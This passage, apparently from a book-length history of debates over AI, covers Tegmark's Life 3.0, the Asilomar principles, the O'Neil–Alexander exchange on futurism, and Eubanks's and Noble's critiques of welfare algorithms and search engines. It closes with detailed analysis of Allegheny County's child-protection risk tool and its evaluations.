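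Tegmark wants robojudges to be identical, so that everyone gets the same treatment. O'Neil's argument about scale applies here, since a prejudiced program would harm people in every courtroom. Identical treatment also would not settle the dispute over COMPAS's false alarms.

Another part of the chapter fits O'Neil's cases better. Tegmark distinguishes verification, which checks that a system meets its specifications, from validation, which checks that its makers chose the right specifications. He illustrates verification with a European rocket that exploded thirty-seven seconds after its launch in 1996 because its software tried to handle a number too large for the space allotted to it. A hiring test that scores every answer as its designers intended but still turns away good workers would pass verification and fail validation.

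On weapons, Tegmark describes how the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system had shown an aircraft descending as if to attack, but it was a different plane. The captain had the final decision and trusted the system. In July 2015 Tegmark and Stuart Russell published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it. Tegmark also fears that cheap drones could select their victims by skin colour.

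Tegmark's discussion of jobs relies on the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his collaborator Andrew McAfee, who think technology is the main cause of growing inequality. They say that since the mid-1970s, American pay had risen about 25% for people with graduate degrees and fallen 30% for the average high-school dropout. Tegmark adds a dialogue between two horses in 1900, one of whom is confident that new jobs for horses will turn up. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. He thinks people can do better than the horses did if governments share out the wealth that machines create, perhaps by paying everyone a basic income. His career advice, which lists programming among the relatively safe choices, now looks less sound.

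Tegmark does discuss present harms, but selectively. He covers war and mass unemployment at length, and these could reach almost any reader. He gives only a few sentences to discrimination by software, which mostly affects people who are poor or black. In the passage on courts, the injustice he describes in detail is the work of human juries, and he names nobody harmed by a risk score.

### An author with an institute

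*Life 3.0* spent two weeks on the *New York Times* general hardback nonfiction list, which is broader than the lists *Superintelligence* had appeared on. It was also on the paper's business list in September and October 2017. Barack Obama named it one of his favourite books of 2018, and Musk called it "worth reading", a phrase he had also used for Bostrom's book.

The reviews were mostly warm. Russell wrote in *Nature* that he was unlikely to disagree strongly with the book's premise. In *Science*, Haym Hirsh called it highly readable and a good companion to *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee's book on automation. The historian Yuval Noah Harari reviewed it in *The Guardian*, under a headline about ignoring the AI apocalypse. The *Wall Street Journal* called the book "lucid and engaging" but warned that many computer scientists still fiercely opposed the idea of a superintelligence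 running amok.

Some of this praise came from people who appear in the book. Russell had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, and Musk had paid for the research programme that followed it. Obama's choice is better evidence of a wider readership, as is a review in a Kentucky newspaper by a professor of counselling. Hughey (2018), in *Tegmark's book requires considerable concentration to understand*, reports finding the book among the new releases at a local Barnes & Noble. He had expected a more difficult book, and he decided that AI's effect on ordinary people's work deserved more attention than the life-or-death scenarios.

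Tegmark also headed an advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute, and dedicated the book to its team. At New Year 2014 he had resolved to stop complaining about problems without seriously considering what he could do about them. That March about thirty people met at his house in the Boston area and agreed that their first big goal should be to make AI safety mainstream. He then wrote an article about the dangers of AI with Russell, Stephen Hawking and the physicist Frank Wilczek. *The New York Times* and many other American newspapers rejected it, but the *Huffington Post* put it at the top of its front page.

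Tegmark credits the article with starting a wave of press coverage that lasted all year, and writes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "further fueled" the debate. He had a reason to give his own article a large share of the credit. But he also writes that he contacted Musk because of Musk's message about *Superintelligence*, so the book helped bring about the $10 million donation, at least by connecting the two men.

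The *Wall Street Journal* thought Tegmark's invitation to readers was noble but naive, and complained that the website he sent them to was "chockablock with promo material for the book". Authors often promote their books, and O'Neil had a business that stood to gain from hers. The more serious problem is that readers who wanted an open conversation were sent to an organisation that already had a position, so their answers would reveal little about what the public wanted.

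Tegmark wanted everybody to take part in the discussion about AI, but he also barred journalists from the Puerto Rico conference because he thought they published people's most provocative remarks and made them angry with one another. His distrust was partly excusable, given the headlines about murderous robots, but the public had to learn about the meeting from its organisers and attendees.

### From Crawford's essay to Asilomar

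The quarrel had begun in print before *Life 3.0* or *Weapons of Math Destruction* was published. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied data's social effects, wrote in *The New York Times* about AI's "white guy problem". She argued that fears of superintelligence were distracting people from discrimination that machine learning was already causing. Her examples included photo software that had labelled black people as gorillas and the risk scores ProPublica had reported on a month earlier. She observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, and argued that a machine predator might be the greatest threat to them but that people who already faced discrimination had more immediate threats to worry about.

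Crawford named Musk and Bostrom, and noted the money and conferences their warnings had attracted. She was therefore reacting to the fame of *Superintelligence*, which is some evidence that the book deepened the division. Her essay makes two independent claims. The first, which researchers tested only years later, is that attention to distant dangers reduces attention to present ones. The second is that people's social position explains which dangers they notice.

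About six months later, Crawford attended one of those conferences. In January 2017 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute brought researchers, executives and philosophers to Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on limits for genetic engineering. According to the institute, the event began with a two-day workshop for the scientists it had funded, followed by two and a half days of wider discussion. The guests included Musk, Larry Page of Google, the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, Bostrom, and Meredith Whittaker, with whom Crawford founded the AI Now Institute later that year.

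The organisers wanted a statement of what such different people could agree on. One of them read dozens of reports on AI and extracted their recommendations. The staff merged these into a list, which they sent to the guests for comment a month before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote the principles that interested them most, and the organisers then surveyed everyone on each version. They kept only the principles that at least 90% of the attendees agreed with, which excluded some that Tegmark particularly liked.

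The final list has twenty-three principles: five about research, thirteen about ethics and values, and five about longer-term issues. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) presents them as the next step after the open letters of 2015. O'Neil would have welcomed several. Under these principles, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, a competent human authority should be able to audit the explanation of any autonomous system a court relies on, and AI should benefit as many people as possible. Other principles call for planning against existential risks and for strict controls on systems that improve themselves.

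### O'Neil's four groups

O'Neil's essay, *Know Thy Futurist*, appeared in *Boston Review* in October 2017. She sorts futurists into four groups by whether they believe in a singularity and whether they worry about the future. Tegmark had sorted views in a very similar way in his first chapter, by when superhuman AI might arrive and whether it would be good, but one of his categories is empty.

| Attitude | In O'Neil's essay | In Tegmark's book |
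|---|---|---|
| Takes superhuman AI seriously and welcomes it | Kurzweil and rich investors who want to live forever | "Digital utopians", such as Kurzweil and Page |
| Takes it seriously and worries | Yudkowsky's followers, effective altruists and, with some hesitation, Musk | The "beneficial-AI movement", such as Russell |
| Sets it aside and does not worry | Enthusiasts who sell technology to conference audiences | "Techno-skeptics", such as the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks |
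| Sets it aside and worries | Critics of existing algorithms, including O'Neil | Nobody |

Tegmark also mentions Luddites, who are certain of a bad outcome and oppose AI altogether. But because he asks only about superhuman machines, he has no group for people who doubt such machines are coming and still find plenty to fear. He would have to put O'Neil in the same group as Ng, who compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

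O'Neil writes that her own group has "no money and not much influence" and consists mostly of women, gay men and people of colour. She describes the first group as mostly young or middle-aged white men who have never been oppressed and assume that a system is good if it works for them. She finds the second group sympathetic but "woefully simplistic" about people's current problems.

The essay also contains arguments that do not depend on who anybody is. One concerns a calculation from the website of Bostrom's institute. It puts the value of cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point at a hundred billion times that of a billion human lives. The underlying sum is:

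value = reduction in risk × expected number of future lives

For a reduction of 10⁻²⁰ to be worth 10²⁰ lives, the calculation must assume about 10⁴⁰ future lives. With a number that large, almost any effect on existential risk, however uncertain, outweighs everything that could happen to people now living. O'Neil objects that suffering is hard to quantify and that such sums give a false impression of rigour. This is a good objection, because nobody can tell a reduction of 10⁻²⁰ from no reduction at all.

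But the case for research on AI risk doesn't depend on that calculation. Tegmark compares such research to home insurance, which people buy because a fire is possible, even if they don't think one is likely. His argument requires only that the risk is too large to neglect and that research might reduce it. O'Neil does not discuss this more modest argument.

O'Neil also objects to how the word "AI" is used. She had heard LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, distinguish AI from algorithms in a talk. He said that playing Go had once counted as AI, but now there was a machine-learning algorithm for it. O'Neil calls this a trick because, if a program stops being AI as soon as it works, AI is always in the future and people can talk about it without discussing what Facebook's algorithm is doing to democracy. This confusion is real, but Tegmark mostly avoids it. He includes failures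 of old and simple software because he thinks they hold lessons for AI.

She concludes that an ordinary person would see no difference between the singularity and a world in which automated decisions already keep them at a disadvantage. It does not matter to a worker whether a superintelligence or the Starbucks scheduling system keeps them poor.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied within days with *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*. The post is very angry and very funny, and makes five objections.

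The first objection is that O'Neil describes futurists' sex, race and wealth in detail but gives no reason to think their forecasts are wrong. This is partly unfair, because she wanted to explain people's motives ahead of a political struggle over whose vision would win, and she admitted that her sorting was unscientific. But the objection holds on the most important point, since she calls existential risks "unlikely" without arguing for it.

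Alexander also complains that she does not understand what a singularity is. She defines it as a moment when technology improves so fast that it changes its nature. But he is right that some of her examples confuse the issue, because medical advances and frozen bodies have little to do with that definition.

His third complaint is that the five technologies she considers worth worrying about are all forms of algorithmic bias, and that she counts better medicine among the hobbies of the rich. He overlooks her remarks about Facebook and democracy, but his point about medicine is fair, since sick people of every class want to get better.

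The fourth objection is that she invents a conflict between people who are on the same side. Alexander compares them to climate scientists, some of whom study hurricanes that are already getting worse while others study cities that may flood much later, and nobody thinks these scientists are enemies. His example from AI is the Asilomar conference. He writes that its organisers were mainly interested in the singularity, but they invited leading experts on algorithmic bias and gave the subject a lot of time. All the participants, he adds, signed principles calling for work on both kinds of problem.

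Finally, he is appalled by the claim that an ordinary person would not notice a singularity. He answers that everyone will be dead if it goes badly, and that poverty and disease may end if it goes well.

Alexander has the better argument in this last exchange if the danger is extinction. O'Neil's claim makes more sense for some of Tegmark's other futures. In the Omega story, a few people own a machine that works perfectly, and everyone else lives under decisions they cannot see or challenge. Someone who had already been denied a job because of a secret score might well find that familiar. Neither writer separated the two cases, although Tegmark had published the material for doing so two months earlier.

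### What a forecaster's background can show

Crawford and O'Neil both thought it significant that the people who feared superintelligence were mostly prosperous men. If such men would be just as likely to fear it whether it was dangerous or harmless, their fear is evidence of neither danger nor safety. The reader still has to examine the arguments, such as Russell's point about objectives that leave out something people care about. The same rule applies to O'Neil's side. ProPublica's case against risk scores rests on thousands of court records, and its strength does not depend on the wealth, race or sex of the people who compiled them.

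Social position is much better evidence about which problems people choose to study. It can influence that choice without anyone believing anything false. A donor who has never failed a hiring test may not think of the problem, and may invite friends to a conference who have never failed one either. Crawford and O'Neil have the stronger case on this point, and Alexander hardly answers it. He shows that O'Neil has not refuted the forecasts, but she was also asking who gets to decide which forecasts receive money.

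O'Neil's statement about money and influence was somewhat exaggerated. She had written a best-seller and had a column at Bloomberg View. Tegmark lists several new ventures with $10 million or more, including an Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, and counts them all as part of the effort for beneficial AI. But he also reports a billion-dollar commitment to OpenAI, so O'Neil was probably right about the proportion, though wrong about the absolute amount.

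### What the signatures can show

Alexander attended the Asilomar conference, so his account carries some weight. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), he describes being star-struck on his first night and says the organisers discouraged detailed reports of who had said what. The institute published videos and slides only with the speakers' approval. An outsider therefore cannot easily check how much time the conference gave to algorithmic bias. Experts on existential risk were prominent. All three founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gave talks or sat on panels, according to CSER (2017).

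Two details in his reply to O'Neil are doubtful. He writes that all the participants signed the principles, but Tegmark writes only that most felt comfortable endorsing all of them, and Crawford's and Whittaker's presence does not show that they signed. The principles also do not mention algorithmic bias. They cover human dignity, cultural diversity, privacy and fairer legal systems, from which a reader can infer an objection to discrimination, but none of the twenty-three mentions discrimination explicitly.

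The 90% rule is also weaker evidence of agreement between the two communities than it seems, because the result depends heavily on the guest list, which the institute drew up. If eight of a hundred guests worked on discrimination, a principle could pass with 92% support even if all eight rejected it. A principle that mattered greatly to those eight would need support from at least eighty-two of the others.

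Tegmark thinks the principles are substantive, and suggests testing each one by stating its opposite. Someone who says that research on existential risk is a total waste contradicts the twenty-first principle, and someone who wants secret risk scores in court contradicts the eighth. The signatories had therefore publicly accepted both concerns as legitimate, but the principles do not rank them or divide any money between them. A signatory could spend an entire budget on either superintelligence or the courts without violating the principles.

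The comparison with climate science has a similar weakness. Cutting emissions helps with both the hurricanes and the flooded cities, so the two groups of scientists can support one policy. Correcting a risk score in Florida would do little to control a superintelligence, though research on making programs easier to understand might help with both. People who agree on all the principles still have to compete for grants where the remedies differ.

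Alexander's other example of cooperation was a $500,000 gift to MIRI from Jed McCaleb, the founder of the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox. To Alexander, the gift showed that the groups were allies or even the same people. In O'Neil's terms, a technology enthusiast had given money to people worried about the singularity, and none of it had gone to her own group.

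## Automating Inequality and the welfare systems it examined, January 2018

Virginia Eubanks published *Automating Inequality* in January 2018, three months after O'Neil told futurists that automated decisions already kept poor people down. The book describes how this happened in three American public agencies that handled welfare benefits in Indiana, housing for homeless people in Los Angeles and child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Eubanks visited all three places and built each chapter around people who had dealt with the system.

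### From the poorhouse to the database

Eubanks calls these systems a "digital poorhouse". Poorhouses took in people with nowhere else to go, including abandoned children, the old and the disabled. Neglect and abuse were widespread. The first American poorhouse opened in Boston in 1662, according to Stephanie Wykstra's review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, and they became common in the nineteenth century. The scientific charity movement later sent caseworkers to investigate which poor families deserved help. Eubanks calls data analysis in welfare "more evolution than revolution", because it continues a moralistic and punitive way of managing the poor that goes back to the 1820s.

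Eubanks dates the digital poorhouse to the 1970s, when welfare agencies began to use electronic databases. In 1973 nearly half of Americans below the poverty line received federal aid, and a decade later only 30% did. The timing fits her account, but politicians were cutting benefits in the same years, and they could have done that with paper files. Eubanks herself puts the politics first and the databases second. Her comparison with the poorhouse is most useful as a reason to ask whether any new system helps people get what the law entitles them to or mainly checks whether they deserve it.

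### A million denials in Indiana

In 2006 Indiana hired IBM and a partner, Affiliated Computer Services, to modernise how it decided who could get food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The contract was worth $1.3 billion, according to Louise Russell-Prywata's review in the LSE Review of Books. The governor, Mitch Daniels, wanted to cut waste and fraud. Eubanks told NPR that Daniels kept bringing up one case, in which two caseworkers had colluded with recipients to take about $8,000.

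Previously, each family had its own caseworker and a local office that kept its documents. The state replaced about 1,500 local caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres, where a family spoke to a different person each time. Applicants faxed their papers to a central office, which lost 283,000 documents. A single missing document or missed telephone appointment could be enough for the state to refuse an application.

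Omega Young, who had ovarian cancer, missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid in the autumn of 2008. She called her local office to explain that she was in hospital, but the state cut off her benefits for "failure to cooperate". She also lost her food stamps and her free transport to medical appointments. She died on 1 March 2009, the day before she won her appeal.

Eubanks counts a million denials in the first three years, 54% more than in the three years before. Russell-Prywata writes that denials doubled, but the 54% is Eubanks's own figure. These figures don't show how many denials were wrong, and the recession that began in late 2007 would have brought in more applicants under any system. The error rate is better evidence, and it rose from 5.9% of decisions to 19.4% between 2006 and 2008, mostly because of incorrect denials, according to Ernest Davis's review in SIAM News (2018).

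The contract helps to explain this, because it made the call centres' response time a key measure of performance but not the accuracy of their decisions. Indiana sued IBM for breach of contract in 2010 and won a $78 million judgment in 2017, which IBM appealed.

Reviewers described the computers' role differently. David Hornung, a professor of social work, wrote in The New Social Worker that a program gave applicants an instant decision. Davis described only a website and an ordinary database, and thought the failure was almost entirely organisational. His account seems closer to the evidence, since lost faxes and call centre staff who did not know the families could have caused most of this damage without any algorithm. Eubanks might not object, because at an event reported in New America's *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse* she said that nothing inherent in the technology made it "another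 boot on the neck of the poor".

### A score for housing in Los Angeles

Los Angeles had about 58,000 homeless people, and Eubanks writes that 75% of them had no shelter. In 2013 the county introduced a "coordinated entry" system to decide who should get the little housing available. Applicants answer questions about mental health crises, drug use and self-harm, and a program scores their answers from 1 to 17, with higher scores for people in greater danger. A second program then looks for suitable housing they qualify for.

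Eubanks concedes that this is better than the old process, which sometimes rewarded people who were best at dealing with bureaucracy. She mainly objects that no ranking can create housing. She quotes Gary Blasi, a public interest lawyer, who said, "Homelessness is not a systems engineering problem, it's a carpentry problem." If twenty people need homes and only ten homes are available, even a perfect algorithm leaves ten people without one.

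Her other objection is to the records. Applicants give their names, dates of birth and social security numbers along with their answers, and the system keeps this information for years even if they never get a home. Sleeping in a park or leaving belongings on a pavement can lead to a fine, an unpaid fine can lead to a warrant, and Eubanks fears that police will search the housing records for people with warrants. Pacific Standard's *How America Uses Digital Tools to Punish Its Poor* (2018) pointed out that she gives no example of police exploiting the data, and called the problem "plausible but speculative". That seems fair, but applicants lose privacy whether or not the police use the records, because tens of thousands of people had to disclose their most private troubles for a small chance of a home.

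### How Allegheny County scores a family

Allegheny County is the hardest case for Eubanks's argument, because its officials had done nearly everything that critics of algorithms ask for. The county consulted the community, published a list of the model's variables, and commissioned an ethical review and outside evaluations. Eubanks called it the best case for this kind of model, but she also told *Jacobin* that it was "one of the most dangerous things I've ever seen".

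The process starts when someone reports a family to the child protection hotline. State law requires the county to investigate serious allegations of abuse. The other reports, about 85% of the total, mostly concern neglect. For these, a staff member called a screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 the screener has also run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a predictive risk model that estimates the chance of a future event from past records.

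The developers, led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, analysed nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014, along with about 800 pieces of information that the county held at the time of each report, according to a research summary by Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The data include birth, Medicaid, mental health, drug treatment, jail and probation records, according to an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center. Race is not an input. The tool gives each child in the home a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest.

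What happens next depends on the score and the children's ages. These were the rules in 2024:

| Highest score | Children in the home | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | At least one under 16 | A "high-risk protocol" notice, without a number | Investigate, unless a supervisor overrides it |
| 1–12 | All aged 7 or over | A "low-risk protocol" notice, without a number | Do not investigate, though staff may |
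| Any other case | Any | The number | None |

The county cannot observe neglect directly, and verified cases of severe abuse are too rare for a model to predict well. The first version instead predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years and whether a court would remove the child from home in that time. Eubanks argues that these outcomes measure the behaviour of neighbours, teachers and officials more than that of parents. She told NPR that people in the county reported black and biracial families three and a half times as often as white ones. Davis added that some callers are malicious and that the hotline cannot screen them out because they are anonymous.

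Later versions of the model dropped repeat reports and predict only removal. The county said it made the change because a high score might reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, which is close to Eubanks's complaint. It began using the first revised model in November 2018, ten months after her book came out, but that doesn't show that the book caused the change. Removal is also still a decision made by officials, so if judges removed poor children more readily than rich ones, removals would misrepresent harm as arrests can misrepresent crime.

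The inputs raise a separate problem. Suppose two mothers drink too much and both get treatment, one through Medicaid and the other through private insurance. Only the first mother's treatment leaves a record in the county's data. If the model treats such records as a sign of danger, only her score goes up, although both mothers did the same sensible thing. Davis saw a cruel choice for parents, because the office that offers poor families help may also take their children away.

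Eubanks also sees a feedback loop, in which a high score brings closer scrutiny, harsher treatment and a tougher judge. Part of this seems wrong because, according to the county, investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it can't directly influence them or a judge. But the model's inputs include past dealings with child protection, so an investigation prompted by a high score can still raise the family's score the next time somebody calls.

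### The Wired excerpt and the county's answer

Two national magazines published very different accounts of the tool that January. On 2 January *The New York Times Magazine* published Hurley (2018), *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?*, which presented the tool as a way to better inform hurried decisions. On 15 January *Wired* published Eubanks (2018), *A Child Abuse Prediction Model Fails Poor Families*, an excerpt that opens in the county's call centre, where Eubanks sat beside a screener and looked at the records of two poor white families.

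The county answered on 31 January with an unsigned statement from the office of its chief executive, Rich Fitzgerald, calling key points of the excerpt inaccurate. Eubanks learned of the statement on 9 February and replied on her website a week later. She praised the officials' openness and good intentions but withdrew none of her claims (Eubanks 2018).

The county objected to Eubanks's claim that the tool targeted poor families. She quoted Erin Dalton, who ran the county's data office, as telling her, "We definitely oversample the poor." Dalton had added that all the county's data systems were biased but could still help to protect children. Eubanks also cited the county's own statement, which she read as showing that using public services raised the score for 55% of families. If so, it did not raise the score for the other 45%. The county and the developers had published the tool's variables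 but refused to give Eubanks their weights, so outsiders could not check how this worked, and a parent could not tell which records counted against her.

The two sides also disagreed about the word "automatically". Eubanks had written that a high enough score automatically triggers an investigation. The county called this false, and she replied that a process is automatic if it goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. The county's usage is closer to the ordinary one, since supervisors in an early study overrode about a quarter of these mandatory investigations. But the default she described is important, because it means an investigation goes ahead when a busy supervisor does nothing.

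Lastly, she criticized the tool's accuracy, writing that the county had acknowledged that staff threw out 30% of the highest-risk cases as baseless. She considered this an unacceptable error rate, but it may not measure error. If supervisors dismissed these reports without an investigation, nobody knows how often either the tool or the supervisors were wrong. The dismissals would also weaken her claim about automatic investigations.

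### What later evaluations found

Eubanks had no results to work with because the tool had been running for only about a year and a half when her book appeared. Two Stanford researchers, who had won the county's contract in 2016, carried out the first evaluation of the tool's effects. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared trends before and after the launch, with 17 months of follow-up. The results suggested that screeners had become more accurate, particularly about white children, but the study was too small to establish much.

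A technical fault in the tool's first year, which caused it to display some wrong scores, provided better evidence about the staff. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared screeners' decisions with the scores they had seen and the scores they should have seen. The decisions fitted the correct scores better, so the screeners were evidently using other information and not simply following the displayed scores.

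Whether the staff's discretion reduced racial disparities depends on the comparison. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities**"*, calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated every child whom the tool placed in its high-risk group. Their figures cover reports on which staff had a choice:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
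|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff using the tool produced a much smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone, but the gap was almost the same as before the county had the tool. Dalton, by then the department's director, told TribLive that the calculation was a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how the county used the tool. She was right that nobody had proposed to remove the staff. Still, the calculation shows what the staff were correcting and why a plan to limit their discretion would matter. The study's findings on accuracy are less secure. In the original version, the tool alone was more accurate than the staff, but the result reversed when the county supplied corrected data.

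*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, July 2026), the latest study of Allegheny County, used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the county introduced the tool, reports involving black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving only white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with the highest scores, the reduction was 6 points, about two-thirds of the earlier gap.

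The study also found that the racial gap in how often courts removed children within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%, when measured against a comparison group of serious abuse reports, which the county always investigates. This estimate is only marginally significant. The share of reports that staff dismissed but that still ended in a removal within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for black children. The tool seems to have narrowed the racial gap partly by directing investigators to more white families at high risk, which helps children in danger but also harms any family that the county investigates without cause.

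Two of the three authors built the tool and still work with the county, so readers have reason to check the results carefully. Caution is also warranted because the overall gap fell sharply in the first year and then widened again, although the improvement among the highest scores lasted. The results also match those of Stapleton and colleagues less closely than they may appear to, because Stapleton's team found hardly any change in the gap after the launch. That team counted children, while Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports, and it covered a shorter period, which may explain the difference.

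All these studies of Allegheny County judge decisions largely by whether officials later removed a child, a weakness Eubanks had identified in the model. A randomised trial in Colorado, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), avoided this by using hospital records. Child protection staff could see a score for some of the 4,681 reported families in the sample but not for the rest. When staff could see the score, children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although staff investigated no more families overall. Black children with low scores also faced fewer investigations, but black children made up only 4% of the sample.

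This is the strongest evidence that such a tool can protect children, and it counts against banning them all. It doesn't settle the argument about Allegheny County, because the Colorado tool used only child protection records that staff could already see, not Medicaid, jail or drug treatment data, and no score led to an investigation by default. Grimon and Mills also calculated that following the score alone would have subjected low-income and Hispanic children to more scrutiny than staff using the score did. That supports both Eubanks's suspicion of the scores and Allegheny County's decision to leave people in charge of them.

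How the tool helps is unclear. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too heavily on a family's history and missed the context. Grimon and Mills suggest that in Colorado the score may have saved staff from searching through old records, leaving them more time to think about the new allegation.

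The results on race, then, are more favourable to the county than Eubanks expected when she told NPR that such systems don't remove bias but "simply move it". Her complaint about class is largely untested, because comparing families who have already been reported cannot show how the county would score a prosperous family whose troubles are known only to a private therapist.

### Readers who already had a cause

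The book received many reviews, most of them admiring. Liza Featherstone called it "riveting" in *The New York Times* and wanted poor people, social service workers and policymakers to read it, according to the list of reviews on Virginia Eubanks's website. The researcher danah boyd compared it with *Nickel and Dimed* and *Evicted*, well-known books about low wages and housing. Kirkus Reviews had welcomed it as an addition to the literature on welfare politics. These readers treated it as a book about poverty at least as much as a book about technology.

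Hornung wrote in The New Social Worker that the book was a warning to administrators who feel pressed to adopt such programs, and that savings made the programs especially tempting. People who defend parents against child protection agencies took up the book even sooner. On 24 January a blog for parents' lawyers recommended the *Wired* excerpt as a companion to the *Times* article. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, which campaigns against needless removals of children from their families, had already called the *Times* article a whitewash. In an update to its *New York Times Magazine on predictive analytics in child welfare* (2018), it wrote that *Wired* had got right everything the *Times* got wrong. In March an opinion piece in Youth Today (2018) used the book to attack a plan to score every child in the county at birth.

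These campaigners already knew that child protection could be unjust to poor families, but Eubanks gave them a year of reporting on a system that few outsiders understood. Some of them also had ties to the book from the start. The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, who endorsed it before publication, sat on the coalition's board and later reviewed the book in the *Harvard Law Review*. At the New America event, Eubanks spoke alongside Cheri Honkala, a veteran welfare rights organiser.

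Computer scientists also read the book, and argued with it more. Davis, who had been sceptical of Bostrom's book four years earlier, called this one "deeply researched" and "extremely troubling". He did not think it proved that computers had deprived the poor of services, since the older systems may have been as bad, but he saw no reason to be confident that the benefits outweighed the lost privacy and the risk of losing a child. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), a study of what the people affected think is fair, cited Eubanks as a voice of public concern.

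Wykstra wanted to know what evidence would satisfy Eubanks, or whether she opposed any algorithm in the county's hotline. The book doesn't make this clear. In an interview with Australia's ABC, Eubanks suggested that designers ask whether a tool increases poor people's control over their own lives, and whether anybody would tolerate it if it were used on people who were not poor. The second question is a harder test than O'Neil's oath for data scientists. County officials who tried to score all parents from their private medical and therapy records would probably be voted out at the next election.

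Public officials had the most power to act on the book, and their response was mixed. Allegheny County kept its tool and later built another for a prevention programme called Hello Baby. In 2022 Oregon dropped a tool modelled on Allegheny's, but the immediate cause seems to have been the Associated Press investigation, as one of its reporters told Marketplace. At least eleven states were using such tools by the time of WNYC's *The Biases Behind Predictive Algorithms for Child Welfare Tracking*.

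Eubanks was on the faculty of the University at Albany and had been a fellow of New America, a Washington think tank. New America lists *The Digital Poorhouse* (Eubanks, 2018), an excerpt published in *Harper's*, among its fellows' work. It is unclear how much the fellowship contributed to her reporting, or whether other grants paid for her travel. The tool's developers have disclosed more about their funding. Since 2014, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein have both had research grants from the Conrad N. Hilton Foundation, among others, and Putnam-Hornstein has also had support from the Ballmer Group, the philanthropy of a former head of Microsoft.

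## Algorithms of Oppression and the racial critique of search engines, February 2018

In February 2018, New York University Press published Safiya Umoja Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, a study of what people found when they used Google to learn about one another, and above all what they found about black women and girls. Eubanks's book, published a month earlier, was about systems that decided who got food stamps or a home. Prosperous people seldom encounter those systems, but most of them used Google every day.

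### An advertising business that people use like a library

Google earns its money by selling advertisements, yet the public, and even schools and libraries, treat it as a neutral reference service. Noble (2018) supports this in the book's first chapter, *A Society, Searching*, with a 2012 survey by the Pew Internet and American Life Project, in which 73% of search engine users said most or all of what they found was accurate and trustworthy. But 62% were unaware of the difference between paid and unpaid results.

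Noble doesn't think the unpaid results are neutral either. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, borrowed their ranking method from scholarship, where a paper that many others cite counts as important. Their formula, PageRank, treats a link from one web page to another as a citation:

page's score = 0.15 + 0.85 × sum of (score of each page linking to it ÷ number of links on that page)

Suppose 20 obscure pages link only to a youth club's website. If no other page links to them, each has the minimum score of 0.15, and the club scores 2.7. A company that puts up 200 such pages, all linking only to its own site, scores almost 25.7, although no reader has ever preferred it. Google tries to stop such tricks and considers many other signals. But Noble objects that a scholarly paper goes through review before anyone can cite it, while anybody with money and skill can produce links, a skill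 that the search engine optimisation industry sells.

Brin and Page had seen part of the problem as students, when they wrote in a paper that they expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

Noble calls the wider problem "technological redlining". Redlining originally meant marking out neighbourhoods by race, so that lenders could refuse or overcharge the people who lived there. Noble extends the word to automated decisions that deepen existing inequalities and profile people by race in new ways. The comparison fits a credit model that relies on postcodes better than it fits a search page, which harms a group's reputation but does not refuse anybody a loan. Noble argues that powerful people can withstand this harm, but people who are already judged by their group are hurt by it.

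### The search for "black girls"

In 2009 a friend, André Brock of the University of Michigan, told Noble that she should see what happened when she googled "black girls". She was stunned, but thought the result might be a passing fault. Later she was looking for something to do with her young stepdaughter and some other girls in the family. She typed the same words and again got pornography, while the girls giggled a few feet away. (The book's introduction dates this second search to autumn 2010, and its first chapter to spring 2011.)

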